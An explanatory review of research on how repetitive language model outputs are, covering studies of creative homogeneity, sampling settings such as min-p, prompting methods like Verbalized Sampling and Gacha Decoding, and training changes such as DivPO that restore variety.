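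The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the one they quote. It describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", where the earlier version had "just two primary clusters". A caption now explains that the random pairs are only a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline". The paper now presents changes to training as one part of the solution, whereas the earlier version said that solutions were needed at the training level. But it keeps its title and its main conclusion that the effect is pronounced, and its limitations section still refers to a dichotomy between the river and the weaver.

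### A million poems

Measuring how much rare material a model can produce requires more than a few dozen answers to one prompt. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, therefore generated 1,130,888 poems with 16 open-weight models. They combined 15 forms, such as the haiku and the sonnet, with 248 topics, and had various models write the requests so that no single wording would shape the results.

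The overlap between two poems is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across the two, leaving out common words such as "the". The overlap was highest for haiku (0.159) and lowest for couplets (0.082). It was higher for every model and every form than for randomly chosen pairs of poems.

The models' poems share some frequent words, but their other habits are too different to suggest a single collective style. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

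The poems also contain many rare words. Even the model with the fewest rhymes, Qwen3 4B, used 9,817 different rhyming pairs. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy" because they can produce varied poetry but rarely do.

This is good evidence that repetitive models haven't lost all their other options, but it doesn't show that a user could find them by repeating a request. The poems answer about 70,000 different requests, and much of their variety may come from the requests, since a poem about incarceration needs different words from one about gardening. Some of the rarest words are French words or mistakes such as "unrelentless".

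In each model's poems, the most common 1% of words accounted for 46% to 62% of all appearances of words in poems, compared with 25% in 1,442 published poems by people. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all appearances of rhyming pairs in the models' poems, compared with 12% in the human poems. The real gaps are probably smaller, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger set of poems contains more rare words, which increases the size of the vocabulary, so the top 1% includes more words. Comparing the human poems with random samples of 1,442 poems from each model would remove this problem. The human poems also set a higher standard than most people could meet, because they were published.

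Word overlap doesn't measure whether answers share the same ideas. The Olmo models had the least word overlap of all, yet an Olmo 3 model chose the same butterfly thirty times in a row.

### Compared with the human originals

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compare a model's answers with the kind of human writing it learned from. They define generative monoculture as a narrower range in the model's output than in its source data for a given property, such as how positive a review is. To use this definition, researchers must specify which property should vary and which data to compare the output with.

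For book reviews, they chose 742 books from the website Goodreads with ten reader reviews each, and had models write up to ten reviews of every book. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative. Because each book had at most ten reviews, a book whose reviews averaged above 95% positive had only positive reviews.

| Who wrote the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | 2.8% |
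| Llama 2 13B, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna 13B (Llama 2 after SFT) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat (after SFT and RLHF) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Nearly all the books had at least one reader who disliked them, but GPT-4 wrote only positive reviews when simply asked for a personalised review. When the request also named a person to imitate, it still wrote only positive reviews for 97.6% of the books. The base model's reviews were close to the readers', which suggests that most of the narrowing happened in post-training.

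Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces variety most, but their comparison doesn't isolate RLHF's effect. Different organisations trained Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat on different examples, so the gap between them could come from SFT. Wu and colleagues also had to guess that Goodreads reviews were in the models' training data. Even if they weren't, the reviews are a useful human baseline because many people wrote them, each with their own reasons for reviewing a given book.

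For the second task, programming, Wu and colleagues compared 20 correct human solutions with correct solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet for 100 easy competition problems. A plagiarism detector found no overlap between the human solutions but a great deal between the models' solutions, which also used a narrower range of algorithms. Because every solution was correct, the greater similarity of the models' solutions wasn't just a result of fewer mistakes.

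This narrowing had benefits. The models' attempts were more than twice as likely to be correct as the human ones, and their programs generally ran faster and used less memory. But if thousands of companies use nearly the same code, one security flaw could affect all of them.

### Does the sameness spread to people's writing?

People rarely publish a model's answer unchanged, and their changes could restore some variety. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with 293 people who each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

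Access to five AI-generated ideas raised the stories' ratings by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story seemed). The writers who scored as least creative on an earlier word test gained most. But the stories in both groups with access to AI were more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, their similarity to the average of the other stories in their group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five.

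Embedding scores for stories cover only a small part of the scale. Among people who worked alone, they ranged over about 8 points, so the increases, though small in absolute terms, were 9% to 11% of that range. Each writer benefits from the help, and the loss of variety is visible only across the whole collection.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, a conference paper on the same studies, reports an increase of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a normal distribution, a random piece made with AI would score higher for similarity to the rest of its group than a random piece made without AI about 59% of the time. According to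 *Doom Researching* (2026), the effect was stronger when the task limited the possible ideas than when it was open-ended.

The size of the effect in society also depends on how many people use the same AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, describe this with a simple formula. If a share x of people use the AI, the average difference between two people's texts is

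(1 − x)² × D(people) + x² × D(AI users) + 2x(1 − x) × D(between)

The three D terms are the average differences between texts by two people who work alone, by two AI users, and by one of each. If texts count only as the same or different, each term is 1 minus the collision probability.

Suppose two people who work without AI have different ideas 90% of the time, as do an AI user and a non-user, but two AI users have different ideas only 30% of the time. When 10% of people use the AI, the chance that two random people have different ideas is still 89.4%. It falls to 75% when half of them use it and to 30% when everyone does. Early adoption can therefore look harmless. If the AI's ideas are unlike people's, a little adoption can even increase variety. This calculation assumes that people who don't use AI are unaffected by reading the work of people who do.

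Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and scientific hypotheses, such as reasons why the stars might be disappearing one by one. As the share of people using AI rose, the quality of the texts generally improved and their variety generally fell. Variety fell fastest when people copied the model's answer, and more slowly when they edited its draft or had it edit theirs. Combining more detailed interaction with a mixture of models preserved more variety.

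The variety of people's ideas seems to depend a great deal on whether they or the AI supply them. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on metaphors, variety fell when the AI proposed the ideas. Writers who used it only to refine and explain their own metaphors produced sets about as varied as those of writers without AI. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an assistant that asked questions left people's ideas more varied than at the start. An assistant that made suggestions made ideas less varied in one experiment but not in another, where people were inventing products.

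The kind of model may also affect how alike the texts are. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays either alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Writing with InstructGPT made different authors' essays more alike and reduced the variety of words and content.

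The amount of help people take from AI also seems to matter. In a randomised trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by heavy users of AI formed a small, separate cluster, while essays by people who only asked for advice or looked things up were closer to those written without AI. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were no less satisfied with them. The cluster appears on another two-dimensional map of embeddings, which has the same weakness as the map of time metaphors. If participants chose how much help to take, the heavy users may also have differed from the others before the trial.

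Evidence gathered outside experiments is harder to interpret because nobody knows exactly who used AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises a study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, in which language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. That would be a loss of individual style rather than of variety in ideas.

Academic writing shows a similar change. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of authors' native languages in research paper abstracts, and found weaker traces in those written since language models came into use than in earlier ones. Having a language model rewrite the abstracts weakened the traces further, by more than the difference between the two periods. The researchers treat this as an upper limit for current practice, because one model rewrote every abstract in full, whereas authors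 use various tools for some of their sentences and many use none.

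## What can prompts and sampling settings do?

Retraining a model requires access to its weights, but anyone can reword a prompt, and many users can change the sampling settings. These settings change how software draws from the model's probabilities, while a prompt changes the probabilities themselves and usually has the larger effect.

### Temperature, top-p and min-p

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, but most of them are nonsense, so developers often add a cut-off. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p adds tokens in order, from the most likely down, until their total probability reaches p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the most likely token's. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

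Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and five words could sensibly come next. Another 30,000 tokens make no sense here and have a combined probability of 0.3%.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 2, min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 85% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 60% |
| thief | 10% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 21% |
| weaver | 3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 11% |
| glacier | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 8% |
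| candle | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 30,000 nonsense tokens | 0.3% | 86% | 84% | 0% |

At temperature 2, each nonsense token has a probability of only 0.003%, but their combined probability is 86%. Top-p hardly helps, because the five sensible words add up to 14% and top-p has to keep about 26,500 nonsense tokens to reach 90%. Min-p does much better. It removes every token less than a tenth as likely as "river", which cuts all the nonsense and only one sensible word. At temperature 1, however, both cut-offs keep only "river" and "thief", so they reduce variety.

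Temperature also never changes how tokens rank by probability. If training had made "candle" as unlikely as each nonsense token, they would stay equally likely at every temperature. We would sample about 30,000 nonsense tokens for every "candle", and any cut-off that removed the nonsense would remove "candle" too.

High temperatures harm long texts most, because every token is another chance for an error. If 1% of tokens were nonsense, 95% of 300-token stories would contain at least one. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested very high temperatures on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. It measured variety with the Vendi score, but counted only answers with at least about 95% of the quality of the model's ordinary ones. For stories, the score was 5.25 at temperature 1. It fell to 3.07 at temperature 3 with a choice of ten tokens at each step, and to 0.03 at temperature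 5 with a choice of twenty. Any set with at least one acceptable story scores 1 or more, so hardly any prompts can have produced one at the last setting. For chat answers, the score rose from 2.41 to 3.46 at the best setting.

The table favours min-p because all the sensible words in it are far more likely than any nonsense token. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested whether real models' probabilities separate valid tokens from invalid ones this clearly. They took possible next tokens at a point in a text, had the model complete the text from each one, and asked another model whether the result was valid. Valid tokens were scattered among invalid ones far down the ranking, so no cut-off could keep all the valid ones and exclude the rest. These losses multiply over a text. If a strict cut-off keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten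 steps, it keeps only 11% of the valid texts.

### Does min-p add variety at all?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tried using min-p to make answers more varied. Most answers were still very similar, and an earlier version of the paper concluded that developers would have to change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of min-p proves little if min-p doesn't increase variety.

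They rely on an earlier reanalysis, also led by Schaeffer, of human ratings collected by min-p's developers. According to the reanalysis, the developers left out a third of the scores, used statistical tests that didn't hold up, and misdescribed comments from raters, who favoured an ordinary sampler more often than min-p. The developers then added a second study and read it as support for min-p, but Schaeffer's reanalysis again found no advantage in quality, variety or the balance between them.

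Banayeeanzade and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they have no sampler of their own to promote. They used the best temperature and cut-off for each method that kept at least 80% of the output valid. Average variety, measured with embeddings, was 0.25 with no cut-off, 0.25 with top-p, 0.29 with min-p and 0.33 with top-k. Each figure has a spread of 0.11 to 0.14, so the ranking is uncertain. Min-p may add a little variety, but the comparison provides no evidence that it beats the older and simpler top-k.

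When the researchers instead removed the tokens judged invalid, and only in the first two steps, variety rose to 0.40. The model had sensible alternatives, but the ordinary cut-offs did not separate them from the invalid ones.

### Verbalized Sampling

A prompt can avoid this problem by having the model write out the alternatives. In Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose alongside their theory of typicality bias, the user asks for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. The model writes all five in a single reply, and the user or a program draws one.

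When Zhang and colleagues asked five times for a joke about coffee, they got the same pun about a coffee that was "mugged" each time. With the new prompt, a single reply contained five different jokes, with stated probabilities of 18%, 12%, 15%, 10% and 7%. These add up to 62%, so to pick one at random, a program must first divide each probability by 0.62, which gives the first joke a 29% chance. Someone who wants several jokes can use all five.

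The method should work even on a model that always gives its most likely reply. If the mugging pun is the most likely single joke about coffee, the most likely list of five jokes still does not repeat it five times. Zhang and colleagues also argue that asking for probabilities brings the answers closer to the distribution learned in pretraining, which asking only for a list would not do.

Tests of the method covered a range of models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the average variety of their creative writing, measured as 100 minus the average percentage similarity between the answers' embeddings.

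| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as with ordinary prompting, but a plain list provided 59% to 89% of that gain. Human raters scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, they rated the two kinds of list about the same (2.93 and 3.01). For stories, they rated the plain list about the same as single answers (2.76 and 2.74) and Verbalized Sampling higher (3.06), so asking for probabilities may increase variety more for longer texts.

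Zhang and colleagues also report that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. That is a lot for a change of wording, but about a third of the diversity is still lost.

Zhang and colleagues found that the effect on quality depended on the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, the score for GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7, and the score for Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 48.7 to 41.5. The score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poems rose from 60.6 to 69.7, but it was judging its own work. A variant that asks for more answers over several turns brought GPT-4.1's score back up to 69.6. In their comparison, the larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as the smaller ones.

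The researchers also tested commonsense reasoning and safety, and report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. For a question with one right answer, though, drawing an answer at random would be a mistake. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and four wrong ones share the rest, a random draw will be wrong 30% of the time, while the top answer will be right. The method also takes more time and computing, since the model writes five answers to deliver one.

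The extra variety can also make for better training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 maths problems with each of several prompting methods, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set. The model's average accuracy on three maths tests was 27.2% without this training and 26.1% after training on problems requested one at a time. It rose to 30.5% with problems from plain lists and 32.7% with problems from Verbalized Sampling.

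### Do the stated probabilities matter?

Independent tests suggest that most of the effect comes from asking for a list, rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts that asked for as many answers as possible to simple questions, with and without probabilities. At up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the acceptable answers with probabilities and 92.4% without. GPT-4o covered 87.2% with them and 92.8% without.

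Geng and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that a plain list often beat Verbalized Sampling and the other published methods they tried. They suggest that their results differ from the original ones because they carefully tuned the number of answers per list and generated up to 512 answers per prompt, far more than earlier studies.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, too, the probabilities that models stated for their candidate replies were evidently not essential. Models played people being urged to donate to a charity, and the researchers compared the donations with those in real conversations, using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. The statistic averaged 0.39 with ordinary prompting. It fell to 0.25 when a program drew each reply using the stated probabilities, and to 0.20 when the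 program ignored them and gave every candidate the same chance. The comparison isn't clean, because the model always offered five candidates in the first case but chose how many to offer in the second.

A stated probability would matter more to someone who wanted a forecast, such as how many travellers will fly to Denver. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models for this kind of estimate. Each prompt described a traveller's age and education, named a departure airport, listed 300 possible destinations and asked for the probability that the traveller would choose each one. The researchers repeated each request up to 20 times.

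The five most likely destinations soon stabilized, while the less likely ones kept changing. For a traveller from Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B named 19 destinations in one answer and 32 across all 20 answers. Distributions differed greatly between models. Llama models of different sizes rarely gave the same five most likely destinations, and the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt.

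At most one of these conflicting distributions can be right, and the study has no records of real journeys to check them against. A model's consistent answers are therefore not evidence that its probabilities are accurate. The stated probabilities may not even match the model's own behaviour. In a pilot test, Huang and colleagues asked for a single destination 300 times and got the same airport every time, unlike the distribution the model had stated. Part of this gap may come from the study's low temperature of 0.2, which makes a destination that would otherwise be twice as likely as another come up 32 times as often.

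This matters a great deal for simulated surveys, where the proportions of answers are the result, but not much for someone who only wants five different jokes.

### Drawing lots outside the model

If models choose poorly from their own lists, a random-number generator can choose for them. To write a story about a dog using Gacha Decoding, a method from Geng and colleagues, the model first lists the decisions to make, such as the setting and the dog's role. It then lists options for the setting, and a random-number generator picks one. The options for the next decision depend on that choice, so a story set in ancient Rome might involve gladiators, which a general list of plots might never include. After the last decision, the model writes the story.

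With Claude Opus 4.8, the Vendi score for acceptable chat answers was 10.6. It fell to 7.6 when the model listed complete plans instead of making one decision at a time. It fell to 5.3 when the model itself had to choose at random from its options, because it favoured those in the middle of the list.

The method still worked under greedy decoding, because the randomness comes from outside the model. Across five sizes of Qwen 3.5, its outputs became more varied as the models got better at following instructions, while ordinary chat answers became less varied.

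On chat prompts, about 55 answers from Gacha Decoding were as varied as 256 from lists. The method may not need less computing, though, because each answer requires a series of lists and choices before the model starts writing. Giving every option the same chance also makes the results varied but not realistic. For example, a generator that picks a nurse's gender this way would make half the nurses men, even though most nurses are women.

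### Can lost variety come back without retraining?

Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3 and concluded that changes at inference, when a finished model is in use, cannot restore lost variety on their own. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that training must change, and that changing the prompt is enough to raise measured variety.

Another experiment compared the plain request for a metaphor with five rewordings chosen in advance, using the same 12 topics and 15 models as the tests of similarity. One rewording asked for a creative metaphor, another told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and a third told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else.

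All five made the answers' embeddings more varied on most measures. With the poet prompt, the effective number of independent directions in the embeddings rose from 17 to 29 within a single model, and from 44 to 120 across all the models together. Longer answers can't explain this, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

The evidence that rewording produces more ideas is weaker. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could sort by idea. But the share of answers it couldn't sort roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality either, so some of the unsortable metaphors may simply be obscure.

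Geng and colleagues provide better evidence that prompts can widen the range of content. They compared stories by features such as premise, setting and ending, and excluded the poor ones. On GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose from 5.25 with ordinary sampling to 9.44 with Gacha Decoding. They didn't compare the stories with those of a base model, so the added variety may be new rather than what training removed.

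The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so people who ask the plain question still get the narrow range of answers. Karouzos and colleagues are right about those people, unless the company that runs the chatbot rewrites their requests behind the scenes, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest it could. However, Dierking and colleagues showed that a model can lose variety in its default answers and still take another view when asked, in which case a prompt is enough. When their training also damaged this ability, instructions no longer worked.

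Real assistants probably fall between these extremes. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of post-trained models with the original pretrained ones, then used the same Verbalized Sampling prompt on the altered and unaltered models. The altered models gave more varied answers in all three model families, with few extra errors. So the prompt alone had failed to elicit some correct answers.

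The language a model reasons in can also affect how varied its answers are. Xu and Zhang (2026) report in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* that combining answers produced by reasoning in several languages increases variety and covers more cultural knowledge and values.

Most users don't see the part of the prompt called the chat template, a fixed set of markers that software puts around each message to show whether it comes from the user or the assistant. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yun and colleagues (2025) in which rigid templates reduced variety further. This is plausible because such markers appear throughout post-training, and assistants may learn to associate them with a particular style of answer. People who run an open model can try it without the template, but users of a commercial chatbot usually can't.

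### Banning Elara

Banning an overused name may just lead the model to overuse another. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tests this with 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Its main measure is the collision probability of the characters' names across all the stories.

The measure has two parts, which show whether repetition has moved from some names to others. One part counts pairs of characters who share a known name, meaning one given to at least 2% of a model's characters without any intervention. The other counts pairs who share any other name. Suppose 30 of 100 characters are called Elara and the rest all have different names. The collision probability is (30 × 29) / (100 × 99), or 8.8%, all from a known name. If a ban turns every Elara into a Lyra, the probability is still 8.8%, but it all comes from a new name and so counts toward the second part.

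Fixed lists of banned names made known names rarer, but new ones took their place. The bans also more than halved the share of names that appear in official registers of real people, so the models were evidently replacing banned names with invented ones.

The researchers, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, propose to keep count instead. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then suggests five sets of names with their probabilities. A program looks up how common each name is in the model's ordinary stories and in the stories written so far, and takes the larger figure as a score. The chance of picking a set is proportional to

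stated probability × exp(−λ × total score)

where λ sets the penalty for common names. Suppose λ is 10 and the model offers two sets. The first has a probability of 60% but includes Elara, with a score of 0.3. The second has a probability of 20% and a score of zero. Their weights are 0.03 and 0.2, so the program picks the second set 87% of the time.

This reduced the average collision probability by about 95%, from 7.3% to 0.4%. Without the count, the placeholders and the draw still reduced it by 89%. Between 42% and 69% of the resulting names were in the registers, depending on the language, close to the share in ordinary stories.

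The count works best for someone who generates many stories, because a newly overused name becomes apparent only after enough stories have been counted. It also covers only names, so a character who is no longer called Elias may still live in a lighthouse.

### Asking for a specific answer

More variety doesn't make answers more specific, since all five answers in a list can be platitudes. Adding detail to the prompt might help. In the example with one general reply at 40% and thirty specific replies at 2% each, suppose the user adds a detail that rules out all but one of the specific replies. If that reply gains the probability of the other twenty-nine, it rises to 60%, and even greedy decoding will select it over the general one.

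A prompt that demands commitment, such as "name the single most likely cause", rules out a general reply but gives the model no new information. A model that hasn't learned the answer may then name the wrong cause, much as the larger Pythia models preferred a definite birthplace for people who didn't exist.

Having the model ask for the missing detail first may be better. In tests by Sadi and colleagues, models answered incorrectly 13 percentage points more often when a question lacked a key detail. That gives a rough idea of how much a good clarifying question would reduce errors, though it would also require an extra turn from the user.

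More detailed instructions seem to help only a little. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) had 20 open models fill gaps of one to three sentences in stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether the text filled the gap without being generic. The average score was 3.70 with no instructions, 3.80 with a paragraph of instructions, 3.78 with a detailed list, and 3.64 with a detailed list and worked examples.

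These instructions explained the task more fully but didn't add facts about the story, so they don't test whether context helps. An average over five qualities could also hide a larger change in how generic the text was. An instruction can also backfire, as when Peters and Chin-Yee asked for accurate summaries and got more overgeneralised ones.

### Names in place of identity labels

The wording of a prompt also affects how a model portrays groups. Lutz and colleagues compared nine ways to make a model speak as a member of a group, based on prompts in 47 earlier papers. They indicated the group by mentioning, for example, "a Hispanic woman", listing her race and gender as on a form, or just calling her "Ms. Garcia". They combined each of these with three ways to assign the role: telling the model to be this person, asking it to think of her, or presenting her details as answers in an interview.

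Names and the interview format worked best. They reduced stereotypes in self-descriptions and narrowed the differences in how well the models portrayed different groups. They also brought the models' answers to opinion questions closer to those of real Americans in the same groups. Wang and colleagues similarly found that typical names often made models' answers for Black men and women more like those people's own.

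A name may reduce stereotypes partly because it is a weaker signal of a person's group. If a model doesn't connect "Ms. Garcia" with any group, it will write about an ordinary woman and do well on a test for stereotypes. The better match with real opinions suggests that the models did pick up some information from the names. However, an answer closer to the national average could also be closer to a group's real opinion than a caricature is.

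A surname and a title also can't reliably indicate a disability or a religion, and they may suggest an age or a social class that the researcher didn't intend. Lutz and colleagues used ten names per group so that no single name determined the result.

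## What can changes to training do, and what do they cost?

Prompting requires a user to add instructions to every request, while training changes how a model responds without them. Developers can change the examples a model learns from or the quantity that training maximises.

### Fine-tuning on many people's answers

If a model's answers are too alike, the obvious remedy is to train it on answers that vary as much as people's do. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han tested how well this works. They calculated the collision probability (the chance that two random answers match) for the model, C(q), and for the people it should imitate, C(p). The collision ratio is

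R = C(q) / C(p)

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as people do. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than people's.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's distribution q equals the human distribution p. The excess above that minimum is KL(p ‖ q), and Skobelev and colleagues prove that

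|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

The proof compares distributions over pairs of answers, because a collision involves two answers. C(p) and C(q) can't differ by more than the total variation distance between these distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between them. That divergence is twice the divergence for a single answer, because the answers in a pair are independent. C(p) and C(q) therefore differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

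A model that fits the human answers closely enough must therefore have about the right variety. But the bound is only useful when people often agree. Suppose the KL divergence is 0.01, so that the rate at which two of the model's answers agree can differ from the human rate by at most 10 percentage points. If two people agree half the time, the model's rate must be between 40% and 60%. If two people agree only 5% of the time, as they might when naming a favourite film, the model's rate could be anything from 0% to 15%. The bound is even looser for stories, because the divergence adds up over every token.

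Training on too little data can make a model's answers either less varied than people's or more varied. Suppose people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, so their collision probability (the chance that two random answers match) is 0.5. After training on small samples, one model might answer yes 70% of the time and another 30%. The average of the two is right, but each has a collision probability of 0.58, so each is less varied than people are. Now suppose 90% of people answer yes, which gives a collision probability of 0.82. A barely trained model that answers yes 60% of the time has a collision probability of 0.52, so it is too varied.

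Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on answers to three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and gave a question with its answer options. Before training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth model's was already close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models had ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could make the ratio worse. On one survey, the ratio of the model that started close to 1 rose to 2.22 before recovering with more examples.

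A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers. If 90% of people answer no and a model answers yes 90% of the time, the ratio is 1. The researchers also measured how much probability would have to move from one option to another to match the human answers. After training, the median fell from 32–76%, depending on the model and survey, to 6–11%. They compared each demographic group separately, so this is good evidence that training can reduce the flattening of groups in simulated surveys.

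The match held for respondents whose answers were not in the training data, though the questions were not new. The paper also cites a test by Xie and colleagues in which fine-tuning on 1,000 records made a model more realistic on unseen surveys.

For programming, the four models wrote 32 programs per problem, and the similarity of two programs depended on how many edits it would take to turn one program's structure into the other's. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with two models too varied and two too repetitive. Fine-tuning on people's accepted solutions moved all four towards 1. The starting ratios are hard to interpret, though. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so a model that made many different mistakes would look varied.

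### Why more examples can make answers narrower

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, by Springer, Advani and colleagues, seems to contradict this. They found that post-training a model on more examples made its stories less varied, and that the models that fitted the examples best had the least variety.

Both results make sense if fine-tuning moves the variety of a model's answers towards that of its training examples. The survey data contain many people's answers to the same question. A typical instruction dataset has one answer per request, often written by one of a few models, so a model that fits it perfectly will give a narrow range of answers.

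Springer and colleagues trained models on sets of about 200,000 simple stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal shares. Models trained on fewer topics wrote stories about fewer topics. Larger base models are more varied than smaller ones, but larger assistants are often more repetitive. The result suggests that this is because larger models can fit narrow examples more closely.

The number of different people who answered each prompt matters more than the total number of examples. Surveys and programming contests already provide many people's answers to the same question, but for most of what people ask a chatbot, someone would have to collect them.

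### Keeping the range of subjects from pretraining

Springer and colleagues propose to take only the manner of answering from the post-training examples, and to keep the choice of subject from pretraining. If x is a prompt, y an answer and z a short description of what the answer is about, the aim is

P(y | x) = sum over z of R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

R is how likely the pretrained model is to choose each subject, and Q is how the post-training data would write it up.

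One model first tags passages of the pretraining text with details such as topics, places and people, and a new model learns to write these tags before each passage. In fine-tuning, tags also come before each example answer, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so fine-tuning doesn't teach it which subjects are common in the examples. When someone asks for a story, the model writes a few tags (perhaps "LOCATION: Baghdad") and then a story that fits them. Software can hide the tags from the user.

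The table shows how varied the stories were. Another model labelled each story on eight features, such as location and genre. The score is the average entropy of those labels, which is higher when the labels vary more.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With annotations | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
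| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper emphasises the 85% figure, the best of the three. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was at most 1.4 points above or below that of ordinary fine-tuning. The largest model solved 36.4% of the GSM8K maths problems with annotations and 35.4% without.

The main drawback is that the method depends on tagging the pretraining text. Most of the benefit disappeared when tags were added only in fine-tuning, so a developer can't simply apply the method to an existing model. Tagging the pretraining text takes a lot of computing, and the tags replaced some of the ordinary text in the training budget. All three models are also tiny by current standards, and some of the variety is odd, as in one story printed in the paper where crime soars and then there is an "alarming decline in the medical field".

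### Preferring the unusual good answer

Two methods from early 2025 change DPO so that unusual answers have more influence.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change the choice of pairs. The model writes many answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO would compare the best answer with the worst. Their method, DivPO, takes the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the most typical of the low-scoring ones as the loser. The loss is the same as in DPO:

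loss = −log σ(β × log [π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β × log [π(loser) / π_ref(loser)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Training lowers the loss by making the winner more likely and the loser less likely, relative to the reference model.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B invented 10,000 people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. It named more than 10% of them Astrid. The table compares it with versions trained on pairs that the model generated throughout training.

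| Model | Distinct values among valid answers | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 24% | 46% |
| After DPO | 9% | almost 100% |
| After DivPO | 54% | 99.8% |

The percentages understate the gain because the original model produced fewer than half as many valid answers, and a smaller set has fewer repeats. The number of distinct values per attribute rose from about 1,100 to 5,400, while the average quality score didn't change. But inventing people is an easy test, since one first name is about as good as another.

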